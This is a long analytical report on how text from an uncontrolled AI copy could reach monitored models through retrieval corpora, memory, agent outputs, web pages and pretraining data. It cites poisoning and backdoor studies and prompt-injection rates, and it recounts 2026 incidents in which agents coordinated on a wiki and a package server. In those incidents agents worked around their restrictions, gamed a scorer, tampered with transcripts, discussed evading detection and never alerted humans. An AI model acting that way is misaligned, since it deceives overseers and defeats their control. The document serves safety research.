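Many organisations give their models a collection of documents to consult, such as internal manuals, case files or saved copies of selected websites. When the model is asked a question, software searches the collection and places only the best matches in the model's context. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li et al., 2026) describes the stages of a typical system.

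First, the software cuts each document into chunks, which are passages of perhaps a few hundred words. A small model then turns every chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that serves as coordinates for its meaning, so that passages on similar subjects point in similar directions. The software does the same with the question and compares it with each chunk, usually by cosine similarity:

sim(q, c) = (q · c) / (|q| |c|).

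In a toy example with two coordinates, suppose the question is (0.8, 0.6). A chunk at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, a chunk at (1, 0) scores 0.8, and a chunk at (−0.6, 0.8) scores 0. All of these vectors have length 1, so the denominator is 1. The software keeps the highest-scoring chunks, often ten. Many systems then apply a reranker, a slower model that reads the question together with each of these chunks and keeps the few that answer it best. The software inserts the remaining chunks into the context next to the user's question, and the model writes its answer.

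A few documents can matter in a large collection because the software ranks documents against one question at a time. A planted document enters the top ten if it matches the question better than the current tenth-best document, even if the collection holds a hundred thousand documents on other subjects. The same is true of older keyword search, which scores each document by which of the question's words it contains and gives rare words more weight.

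PoisonedRAG, an early attack that exploits this weakness, puts the target question itself into the planted document so that the two match. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of matching in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*. They used 623 test questions for two collections of scientific and medical texts, SciFact (5,183 documents) and NFCorpus (3,633). For each question, they added one, three or five documents that contained its full wording and checked whether any reached the top ten results.

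With five planted documents, about 0.1% of the collection, at least one reached the top ten for every SciFact question under every search method tested. On NFCorpus, this happened for 82% to 100% of questions, depending on the method. A single planted document was almost as effective when the search combined keywords and meaning, reaching the top ten for 100% of SciFact questions and 89% of NFCorpus questions. The extra documents mainly pushed out legitimate ones. On SciFact, five planted documents took up half of the top ten on average, and the share of questions with at least one relevant document in the top ten fell from 66% to 55%.

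An outsider rarely knows the exact question, so tests that assume partial knowledge are more informative. Sung and colleagues took 162 longer SciFact questions and gave the planted documents only a few random words from each. With two words, about a fifth of the meaningful ones, the planted documents reached the top ten results for 39.5% of the questions. With four words, they did so for 89.5%. An uncontrolled copy might do better than random selection, because when a monitored model writes its own search queries, a copy of that model could guess the wording fairly well if it knew the task.

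The collections were small, however, and a document faces more competition in a larger one. *SilentRetrieval* (2026), which tested another poisoning method against 3,452 questions, found that both retrieval and the attack's success declined overall as the collection grew. Sung and colleagues also measured only whether a document reached the context, not what a model would do with it.

Chunking and reranking also remove a good deal. Nie and colleagues measured what fraction of a planted document's similarity to the question its best chunk keeps. If the whole document scores 0.8 and its best chunk scores 0.24, for example, the chunk keeps 0.3. They estimate that a chunk needs to keep about 0.7 for a reranker to promote it reliably. At the smallest chunk size they tested, PoisonedRAG documents kept a median of 0.32, and all of them fell below the threshold. Documents from an attack they designed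 for systems that chunk and rerank kept 0.81. The older success rates therefore overstate the danger to a modern system, but chunking alone doesn't remove it.

Rerankers rank passages higher when they read well and answer the question, which filters out some crude planted documents but not a useful page that also contains a message. People may not notice such a page either. In the *SilentRetrieval* study, ten annotators flagged 57% of PoisonedRAG documents as suspicious but only 15% of documents made with the newer method.

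Whether an uncontrolled copy can write to a retrieval corpus depends on where the documents come from. A collection built from public web pages is nearly as open as the web, though new text doesn't enter it until the next crawl. A company's internal collection is closed to outsiders unless it takes in mail, tickets or uploads. Planted text stays until someone removes it and rebuilds the index, and until then the system can retrieve it for every matching question.

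A search can leave an excellent trace if the operator sets up logging. In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) recommend logging which documents the search returned, along with their ranks, hashes and provenance (where each came from and who could have changed it). They also suggest looking for a document that keeps appearing in unrelated sessions. This would expose a document written to match every query, but would be unlikely to expose one written for a single narrow subject.

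### Persistent memory

Without persistent memory, nothing from one session carries over to the next. With it, the assistant, or a separate program that watches the conversation, saves notes about the user, and the software puts some or all of them into later sessions. Outsiders can't write to these notes directly, but they can write a document that leads the assistant to save something false.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested this on six models in May 2026. They built 700 cases, each pairing a document (a news article, a legal filing, some code) with a false memory that an attacker might want the assistant to keep. Of these memories, 500 concerned how the assistant talks or what it believes about the user, and 200 concerned actions it takes with its tools. The researchers used an automated search to find a reusable text that made assistants save the memory,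 and added it to each document. They then measured separately whether the assistant saved the memory, whether a later session brought it up, and whether the assistant then acted on it.

The models differed most in how often they saved false memories. When the assistant managed its own memory, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the false memories about conversation and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2%. For false memories about actions, GPT-5.5 saved 91.5% and Sonnet 4.6 saved 6.5%. What happened after a memory was saved depended heavily on whether the new request was related to it.

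| Stage | Related request | Unrelated request |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation: memory brought up | 90–95% | 3–8% |
| Conversation: used once brought up | 42–85% | 0–6% |
| Conversation: all three stages together | 41–74% | 0–1% |
| Actions: memory brought up | 94–98% | 13–18% |
| Actions: used once brought up | 60–89% | 6–17% |
| Actions: all three stages together | 3–66% | 0–5% |

The ranges cover the six models. The high rates for use apply only to memories that were already saved and retrieved, so they are not the success rate of the whole attack. For actions, Sonnet 4.6 used 60% of the related memories that reached it, but multiplying the rates for saving, retrieval and use gives 0.065 × 0.94 × 0.60, or about 4%.

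The study supports only limited conclusions about ordinary use. The researchers found the attack text through an extensive search, and a simpler text from earlier work, disguised as a user review, made the two GPT models save under 5% of the memories. The results also depended on the surrounding software, since GPT-5.5 saved far fewer memories when the researchers gave it the set-up of another company's assistant. The researchers checked 25 cases by hand in the public versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 worked in each. Because they picked those cases from attacks that had already succeeded, this result shows that the problem exists in real products, but not how often it occurs.

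An uncontrolled copy could use a monitored copy's memory to make its influence last. If the monitored copy reads a page and saves a note, that note could affect the user's sessions for months, even after the page is taken offline. A willing model could also save a note about a message it had found, without being tricked by the text. Most assistants keep a separate memory for each user, though, so a note would usually affect only one person's sessions. The note is easy to find if anyone looks, but it may not record which document it came from.

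### The output of other agents

Companies increasingly divide a task among several agents. One searches, another writes code, and a third checks the result. Each receives text that another model wrote. Agents also connect to outside services, tools and data through standards such as the Model Context Protocol.

The software passes one agent's output to another automatically, usually within seconds, and the receiving agent can do little to avoid reading it. An uncontrolled copy could write to this pathway by running a service that other companies' agents use. More simply, it could get text to an agent that reads the web and rely on that agent to repeat it. Zhang and colleagues warn that reusing one agent's output as another's input can spread hostile text through a system, and they recommend logging each reuse.

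When one agent summarises a page for another, the summary can help or hinder a message hidden in that page. It drops the page's address and layout, so the next agent may mistake a stranger's claim for a colleague's finding. But it also drops details that seem irrelevant to the task, which would probably include a message hidden in an otherwise dull page. The message is therefore much more likely to get through if the first agent is willing to preserve it than if that agent summarises honestly.

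Text that agents pass to each other this way normally lasts as long as the task. It can last longer if the agents share files or a message board, as some did in 2026. Within one company, the record of these exchanges can be complete because the same operator runs every agent. When agents from different companies interact, each company sees only its own records.

### How often an injected instruction works

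*Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that OWASP, a software security non-profit, still ranks prompt injection as the top risk for language models. Developers now publish success rates for these attacks in system cards, the testing documents released with new models. The most widely quoted recent figures come from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. It contains 1,130 unique attacks in 28 scenarios involving coding, tools and graphical interfaces, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026).

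| Model | Attack succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Anthropic published these figures in July 2026 with its own model, Opus 5. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt-injection test. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, Cross gives a score of 97.13% against indirect injection, which would mean about 3% of attacks worked. But OpenAI used a different test, so that figure can't go into the same ranking.

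How often attacks succeed depends on where the model is working. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. In a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

Safeguards outside the model also reduce successful attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in Anthropic's browser test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time without these safeguards, and in none of 129 scenarios when software screened what the model read and blocked dangerous actions. In a comparable test, safeguards lowered the rate for the previous model, Opus 4.8, from 31.5% to 0.5%, according to VentureBeat.

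These figures also show that repeated attempts can be far from independent. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed with probability 1 − 0.969¹⁵, or about 38%, but the measured rate was 20%. The rate was evidently lower because the successes were concentrated in certain situations, while attempts in others failed every time.

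A low attack success rate is weak evidence about attacks the test left out. Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a large collection of attacks may be one attack repeated many times, and that training on more of them left some agents easier to hijack. PromptArmor, a security company with a commercial interest in the subject, claims in its *FrontierBreach* benchmark that attacks succeeded against leading models from every provider. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) considers prevention impossible in general but sees real progress in specific cases, which fits the published rates well. An uncontrolled copy might also succeed more often than those rates suggest, since it could test a text on itself first.

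The rates have almost no bearing on messages, because these tests measure only whether someone can trick the model. If a monitored model read a message, understood it and quietly decided to help, the test would still count it as fully resistant.

Anthropic's results suggest that the two properties can vary independently. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model to that date on the outside injection benchmark. Mythos 5.1 was also among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at completing covert side tasks undetected, which the company takes as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. These results don't show that Mythos 5.1 would want to help a free copy, but a model that is hard to trick could still be good at hiding its help if it did want to give it.

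### The pathways ranked by openness

Openness here means how easily a stranger with no inside access can get text in front of a monitored model. It depends on both who can write to a pathway and how likely a model is to read the result, so public datasets rank below mail even though anyone can upload one. The order is a judgement, since nobody has measured all seven pathways in the same way. It doesn't reflect how dangerous each pathway is. Memory, for example, comes last because outsiders can't write to it directly, but text that gets in can outlast the page it came from.

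| Rank | Pathway | Arrival and lifetime | Trace | Reason for the rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Live web pages and search results | Minutes to weeks; lasts as long as the page | Address and time, but the page may change | Anyone can publish, and models choose pages by themselves across many subjects |
| 2 | Code repositories and packages | Minutes, or at the next update; often lasts for years | Version, hash and history | Any account holder can publish, but a project has to use the package or read the issue |
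| 3 | Documents, mail and tickets | Seconds; often kept for years | Sending server and time | Strangers can write directly to a model's inbox, but reach one organisation at a time |
| 4 | Public datasets | At once; often lasts for years | Upload history and the user's copy | Any account holder can upload, but deployed models open few datasets and read only parts of them |
| 5 | Retrieval corpora | At the next indexing; lasts until removal | Good if the operator logs sources and hashes | Open where the collection takes in public text, closed where staff choose every document |
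| 6 | Output of other agents | Seconds; usually lasts for one task | Complete within one company, partial between companies | An outsider must run a service the agents use, or first reach another agent that passes the text on |
| 7 | Persistent memory | Next session that brings it up; can last for months | Visible note, often without its source | An outsider needs a model to read the text and save it, and the note usually reaches one user's sessions |

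## Cases in 2026 of model instances leaving messages for one another

In two incidents in 2026, instances of OpenAI's models left messages that other instances found and used. One group wrote on a public wiki, and the other wrote on an internal package server, from which agents download software. All the writers were OpenAI's own instances, so no uncontrolled copy took part, but the incidents show how instances behave once they can write somewhere that other instances look.

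### A little-used German wiki

DSEWiki is a 25-year-old German-language wiki for programmers that people had edited only about 20 times in the previous decade. In late August 2026 a group of outside researchers, including Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, searched the open web for stray AI agents and found about 18,000 posts, most of them on this wiki. The agents had given themselves more than 3,700 names over about six weeks. Around half of the names seemed to refer to OpenAI, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*.

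The researchers worked out the task from the posts. Each agent had to look up public statistics to answer a series of questions, usually five. One agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, then a 43-minute break, and then only 65 seconds for a later question. Notes from earlier agents were very useful because many agents received questions that others had already answered, and an agent that knew the later questions in advance could spend the break finding the answers. The researchers could not tell whether the task was part of training or an evaluation.

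OpenAI meant these agents to read the web without writing to it, but that restriction failed. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) reports that the agents made test edits on one wiki on 11 May and began posting lists of links on another, DSEWiki, on 24 May. Activity jumped on 16 June, and they made about 13,000 edits over the next week. By then they were addressing each other directly, asking for answers, pooling results and sharing ways around their restrictions. One agent reported that it had used such a workaround successfully 14 minutes after another had posted it.

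Other agents clearly read the posts. The tool that OpenAI's models use to fetch web pages usually requested a page within minutes of an edit to it. The site logged 380,901 requests from that tool in June.

It is less clear why so many agents ended up on the same obscure wiki. Willison thinks they knew what kind of wiki would suit them and went looking for one, which would mean that instances used shared knowledge to reach the same place. He also suggests another explanation, which he would like OpenAI to confirm or deny. If the agents were in training and those that used the wiki scored better, training would have rewarded going there, and later instances would have known about it from the start, without having to guess.

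The agents' use of other sites fits the first explanation somewhat better, since instances that had all learned one address would have less reason to use others. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites by 10 September. One was a high-school teacher's chemistry wiki, which agents edited nearly 30 times from May to July, according to Fortune (2026). Most of these finds were only a handful of posts. Much of the activity had not been independently confirmed, and the volunteers had not linked most of the new sites to any company. Both explanations could also be true if the first agents found the original wiki by searching and later ones learned of it in training.

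OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026). OpenAI also said the activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face breach, and disputed an outside expert's description of it as attempted hacking. The counts and the accounts of the agents' task and motive come from the outside researchers, who had the posts and server logs but not the agents' reasoning.

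### The package server

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the fullest account of the messages behind the Hugging Face attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI with access to the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning.

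The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent gets a program with a known security flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve hidden data. An estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the flaw can't be used to retrieve the data. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents from 7 July onwards, each meant to work alone. About 95% of those that took part in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

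On 8 July an agent with an impossible task noticed that other agents were using the same package server and that it could leave text there. It had known for about seven hours that it could write to the server before it thought of asking other agents for help. That delay suggests it worked out the idea itself instead of following a learned routine. Five hours earlier, other agents had started a separate board on the same server, but this agent didn't know about it.

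Agents looking for a way to cheat browsed the server and came across the messages. "We've found other agents!" one of them wrote. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

Agents that read the board answered questions, shared tools and took on work for one another. The agent that started the board gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and more time left. The newcomer then sent out hundreds of assignments, and many of the agents that accepted them delegated parts to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to the newcomer.

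Most of this effort went into fooling the software that scored the tasks. The agents had found a way to calculate the hidden data for any task within hours, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer they had obtained improperly. OpenAI ran no such check, but hundreds of agents spent days trying to get past it. On 11 July they attacked Hugging Face, mainly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined it.

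The agents also used Hugging Face datasets to pass files to each other, though Wijk and colleagues think such side channels carried only a small minority of the messages. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that agents copied some private data into a public dataset, but this doesn't establish that other agents read it there.

OpenAI has confirmed the message boards and the attack. It says it normally keeps agents apart but lets some delegate work to others. Shivam reports that OpenAI's list of what went wrong includes unauthorised communication and agents adopting goals from one another. The findings about motives are less certain because Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, and they found that it made mistakes and often sided with the agents it was reading about. OpenAI also set the scope of the review, which left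 out the message boards that agents had used in training since May.

### How long it took people to notice

| | Public wiki | Package server |
|---|---|---|
| First messages | 24 May | May, and again on 8 July after OpenAI wiped the server |
| First visible disruption | 2 June: a moderator deletes the posts as spam | 4 July: the agents' traffic causes an outage |
| OpenAI responds | 21–22 June: staff apparently visit, and posting stops | 6 July: OpenAI replaces the server. 19 July: it discovers the second round |
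| Public learns of the messages | 4 September | Early August |

The wiki's moderator reacted after nine days but had no reason to suspect anything more than spam. When the agents noticed the deletions, they made backup copies of their pages. The outside researchers infer OpenAI's response from logged visits from the company's office addresses, which began on 21 June, four weeks after the first post. The agents stopped a day later, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July. Reuters' sources, however, say OpenAI officials learned of the incident "weeks" before it became public in September. Both accounts could be right if some staff knew in June and told senior colleagues later.

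Stan (2026), in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*, stresses that the public learned of the breakout from two people searching the internet, not from any monitoring system. That is true of the public disclosure, but OpenAI's staff appear from the logs to have found the wiki in June, and it is unclear what first led them to it.

Agents had been leaving notes on the package server for about two months before the outage led to an investigation. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI then cleared the messages, patched the hole the agents had been using and believed it had fixed the problem. New agents had a message board running again two days later. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems on 16 July. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI found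 the attack on its own server on 19 July and realised only the next day that the Hugging Face breach was part of the same incident.

These delays occurred even though the wiki was public and OpenAI had the transcripts of its own agents. According to Shivam, the company had seen agents using the message board before the breach but had not understood why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

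### Whether any agent warned a human

Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts for agents that considered telling a person about the hacking or cheating. They found three to six such agents out of about 1,300, and none of them did. One dismissed the idea because reporting exposed passwords wasn't its task. Another noted that it had no user to tell. Others raised their concerns on the message board, which they treated as a reasonable authority. One agent thought of emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access but asked the board first, and another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access).

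A reader might report a message from a free copy. If each of 1,200 readers had an independent chance r of raising the alarm, the chance that none did would be (1 − r)¹²⁰⁰, which falls below 5% once r exceeds about 0.25%. No reader here raised the alarm, which suggests that r was lower than that. But the readers were far from independent, since each could see that hundreds of others were taking part. They also wanted to cheat, and had nobody in the conversation to tell. An assistant that finds a strange message while helping a user is in a different position, so these transcripts are weak evidence of what it would do.

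For the wiki, the agents' reasoning isn't public, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether any of them considered a warning.

### Testing the incidents against the five conditions

Neither incident meets the condition that a free copy exists and can publish. But the wiki shows that publishing is not much of an obstacle. Agents wrote to the web for weeks even though OpenAI had tried to stop them, and a free copy would face no such restriction.

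Both cases had an open input pathway. Anyone could have edited the wiki, and OpenAI's agents were fetching its pages thousands of times a day. But a free copy could have reached the internal package server only by breaking in or by having a monitored agent pass its text along.

The monitored instances read the messages, and the main reason seems to be that readers and writers were in nearly the same situation. They had the same tools and similar tasks, and many were stuck on the same problem at the same time, so their contexts were similar as well as their weights. In the coordination games, the researchers created this similarity by asking every copy the same question, and here the benchmark had much the same effect. A free copy would not have that advantage unless it knew what the monitored model was working on.

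Even so, most agents never used the main board. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 that used it were at most 6%. Many of the others had solvable tasks and no reason to look around, so this percentage isn't a failure rate.

On 9 July an agent on the board created a mailbox where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, but called its version an inbox. It then tried to write to a third agent's inbox, which didn't exist because that agent had not yet heard of the idea. Other agents adopted the convention only after seeing it. A free copy and a monitored copy might likewise think of the same solution, but if they had to guess, they would also need to agree on details such as the name.

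Agents could easily recognise the messages because they were in plain text and many named the reader's own task. Some were so terse that Wijk and colleagues doubted an outsider could have followed them, yet other agents often understood them at once. The investigators suggest that the agents had enough shared background because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

Knowing who had written a message was harder. On 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action nobody wanted. Agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically. At least 19 posted keys and sent 429 signed messages, though at least one agent acted on a signature without checking it. Such a signature proves that two messages came from the same writer but not who that writer is, so a reader could not have used it to tell a fellow agent from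 an uncontrolled copy or from a developer setting a trap.

The instances that read the messages acted on them, and for weeks nothing stopped them. Whether this is evidence that a monitored copy would help an uncontrolled one depends on why they acted. The best argument that it is evidence is that some agents hurt their own chances to help others. Some agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their tasks, because the results would help the rest. Many shared discoveries that were of no use to themselves, and Wijk and colleagues saw no free-riding.

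But this is weak evidence of loyalty between copies. Many of the volunteers believed they had already failed, and others had pressed them to take part. They helped whoever was on the board, which included instances of two different models. OpenAI had also trained its agents to collaborate in some settings, which one of its researchers thought could explain why they accepted assignments from strangers. An AI classifier tagged the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, giving some agents several tags. It tagged 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 25 as following a direct assignment and only 21 as helping their peers. The investigators did not have time to check these tags closely.

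The agents also did not hide the meaning of what they wrote. Some on the wiki discussed how to avoid detection, and some on the package server tampered with their transcripts, mostly to fool the scorer. But anyone who opened the wiki could read the messages. Hiding a message in what moderators and monitors would take for ordinary text is harder, and these agents did not need to do it.

The messages mostly offered the instances that read them help with tasks they were already trying to complete. An uncontrolled copy that offered useful answers would be closer to these incidents than one that asked a monitored copy to work against its developer. The monitored copy might use the answers regardless of who had written them.

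## How planted text could enter training data, and how much it takes

The messages on the wiki and the package server could affect only the instances that read them, whereas text in the pretraining data can affect every instance of the next model. But planted text has to get through many steps to reach that data, and a free copy would control almost none of them.

### From a web page to a training run

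The developers of the strongest models publish little about how they collect text, so most measurements come from open projects. Many of these projects start from Common Crawl, a public archive made by regularly crawling (automatically visiting and saving) a large part of the web. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3, an open training dataset, and 100% for two others, FineWeb and DCLM.

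They also estimated how much text would survive filtering if strangers added it to existing pages as comments. They scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl snapshot, replaced the comments they found with planted ones, and ran those pages through Dolma 3's filters, without posting anything on real websites.

Only 3.4% of the pages had comments. A program then extracts the main text of each page and discards menus and other clutter, and 71.9% of the planted comments survived this. Next, a set of rules rejects pages that are on blocklists, have an unusual length or contain too many symbols or repetitions (28.8% passed). A language filter keeps only English text (40.4% of the remainder passed), and a small model scores the writing for quality (47.1% passed). Multiplying these gives

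0.034 × 0.719 × 0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 ≈ 0.0013,

so a comment aimed at a random page has about a 0.13% chance of reaching the dataset.

Someone who chose only pages with comments would do much better, at about 4%. But the estimate assumes that all these pages accept comments from strangers and that the crawler comes back after the comment appears. A closed developer may also use stricter filters than Dolma 3's.

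| Step | Share that survives | Typical delay (rough estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Not measured; moderators and spam filters remove some | Minutes |
| Crawl | Not measured; many sites block crawlers | Weeks to months |
| Text extraction | 71.9% | Months, for the whole dataset |
| Rules, language and quality filters | 5.5% | Part of the same work |
| Deduplication | All, in this test | Part of the same work |
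| Mixing | Depends on the developer's recipe | Part of the same work |
| Training, testing and release | Everything in the mix | Several more months |

Deduplication, which removes repeated documents, made no difference here, probably because the pages around the comments differed. It would matter more if an uncontrolled copy put the same text on many of its own websites.

During mixing, the developer decides how much to use from each source. If a developer trained on a tenth of the filtered web pages, about 25 of 250 planted documents would remain. Sources with a good reputation, such as Wikipedia, often get extra weight. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed planted gibberish and repeated instructions but kept about two-thirds of planted claims.

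The filters mostly check form. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied tools that opponents of AI run to sabotage crawlers. One of them, Poison Fountain, serves code with deliberate errors. The researchers found defects in 66.5% of its samples, yet 93.6% of all its samples passed a public filter for training code, compared with 95.0% of real code. Another kind of tool traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Only 16.4% of that text passed the filters, but a trivial change in formatting raised this to 91.9%.

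Some of this output has already reached public datasets. Common Crawl holds 564 distinct documents from three addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit, and FineWeb, a public training dataset, contains one maze page from early 2025. Hostile text can evidently get into training data this way, though a single page is far from enough to teach a model anything.

### Datasets that outsiders could alter

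An outsider who publishes a page normally can't know whether a dataset will include it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that for some datasets an outsider could be almost certain, because the maintainers had announced which pages they would use or when they would copy them.

The first weakness affected datasets of captioned images, which are too large or legally awkward to hand out. The maintainers instead publish a list of web addresses, and each user downloads the images. By then, some of the domains have expired and anyone can buy them. The researchers calculated that $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets, LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) or COYO-700M. They bought a few domains to count visitors, served no images, and recorded more than 800 downloads that they could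 have poisoned. In a separate test on their own machines, replacing 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) made the trained model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time.

The second weakness was in the snapshots of all its articles that Wikipedia regularly publishes for others to use. Their timing was predictable, so an attacker could make a malicious edit just before the snapshot, which would keep the edit even if a volunteer soon removed it from the live site. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles, and a median of 8.2% in other languages. They made no edits themselves, and they expected bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker below these figures.

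To address the first weakness, they proposed that maintainers publish a hash of every image, so that a user's software can discard any image that has changed. Six datasets have done this, and the most popular download tool can now check the hashes. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared did not include hashes. This check also discards images whose changes are harmless. In one collection of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes.

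They proposed that Wikipedia copy articles in random order, or hold each snapshot back while trusted editors correct it. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits that editors catch from 50% to 90%. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the problem, but the paper's list of adopted fixes includes no change to the snapshots.

Neither remedy works for Common Crawl, because it has no trusted original to compare a page with and no editors to review changes. It does store the pages themselves, so the expired-domain attack doesn't work on copies it has already made. An uncontrolled copy that wrote ordinary web pages would be using the part of the training data that is hardest to check.

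### How many documents a backdoor takes

Researchers used to express the amount of planted text an attack needs as a share of the training data. Larger models train on more text, so needing a fixed share would make them harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per weight (a token is a fragment of text, often a word or part of one). They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double that amount, which makes eight combinations of model and dataset. They ran each combination three times with each number of planted documents (100, 250 or 500), for a total of 72 runs.

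The planted documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. If a model assigns probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N tokens of a text, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

A perplexity of 100 means the model gave a typical token a probability of about 1%. An increase of 50 after the trigger already meant noticeably garbled text. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but 100 documents were not enough to create the backdoor.

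The 13-billion-parameter model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but the extra text did not protect it. A likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so the model sees almost no examples of normal behavior after the trigger. The researchers also point out that larger models learn more from each example.

In a second experiment, the researchers resumed training a half-trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on the number of planted examples the model was trained on. The researchers then continued with at least 1,700 steps of clean training, and the backdoor slowly faded. How fast it faded depended on how they had spread the planted examples through the earlier training, but they compared only three arrangements and drew no general rule.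 Planted text that appears early in a long training run may therefore have less effect than text that appears near the end, and the free copy can't control that order.

### Whether the effect survives later training

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained five models with 604 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each. They then turned the models into assistants, a step Souly and colleagues later left out, by fine-tuning them on clean example answers and on pairs of better and worse answers. The planted documents imitated chats, but their formatting differed from the final assistant's because an outsider would not know that format.

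With 0.1% of the data planted, three of four attacks had a measurable effect on the finished assistant. One made it produce gibberish after a trigger, which worked on up to 100% of prompts. Another made it repeat its private instructions. The third needed no trigger and shifted its answers, for example about which of two products was better. The fourth was meant to make it comply with harmful requests. It failed because the models had never learned to give coherent harmful answers, not because safety training stopped it.

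The gibberish attack still had a clear effect when the researchers cut the share to 0.001%, or one million of their 100 billion tokens. That would fill about 600 of Souly and colleagues' documents, which averaged 1,680 tokens. The next share the researchers tried, 0.0001%, would fill about 60. The two studies are therefore fairly consistent, with attacks succeeding at 250 and 600 documents and failing, or having no clear effect, at 60 and 100. The comparison is loose, because the chats may have been much shorter than those documents.

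Planted beliefs seem to survive fine-tuning less well. Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on data that included text favouring one of two rival companies. When this text made up 0.1% of the data, the largest model chose the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did before fine-tuning, but only 2.6 points more often afterwards. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

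Results for backdoors planted at later stages also vary. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training switched off a backdoor from an earlier round of fine-tuning. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean fine-tuning reduced a backdoor's success from 100% to between 7% and 20%, and that reinforcement learning did not reliably remove the rest. Neither a developer nor an outsider who plants a backdoor can be sure whether it will survive later training.

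### A fixed count or a fixed share

The difference between these two measures becomes very large for a big model. At 1,680 tokens each, 250 documents contain 420,000 tokens. If a developer trains on 15 trillion tokens, a 0.001% share is 150 million tokens, or about 89,000 documents of the same length.

| | If a fixed count is enough | If it takes 0.001% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Documents needed in 260 billion tokens | 250 | About 1,500 |
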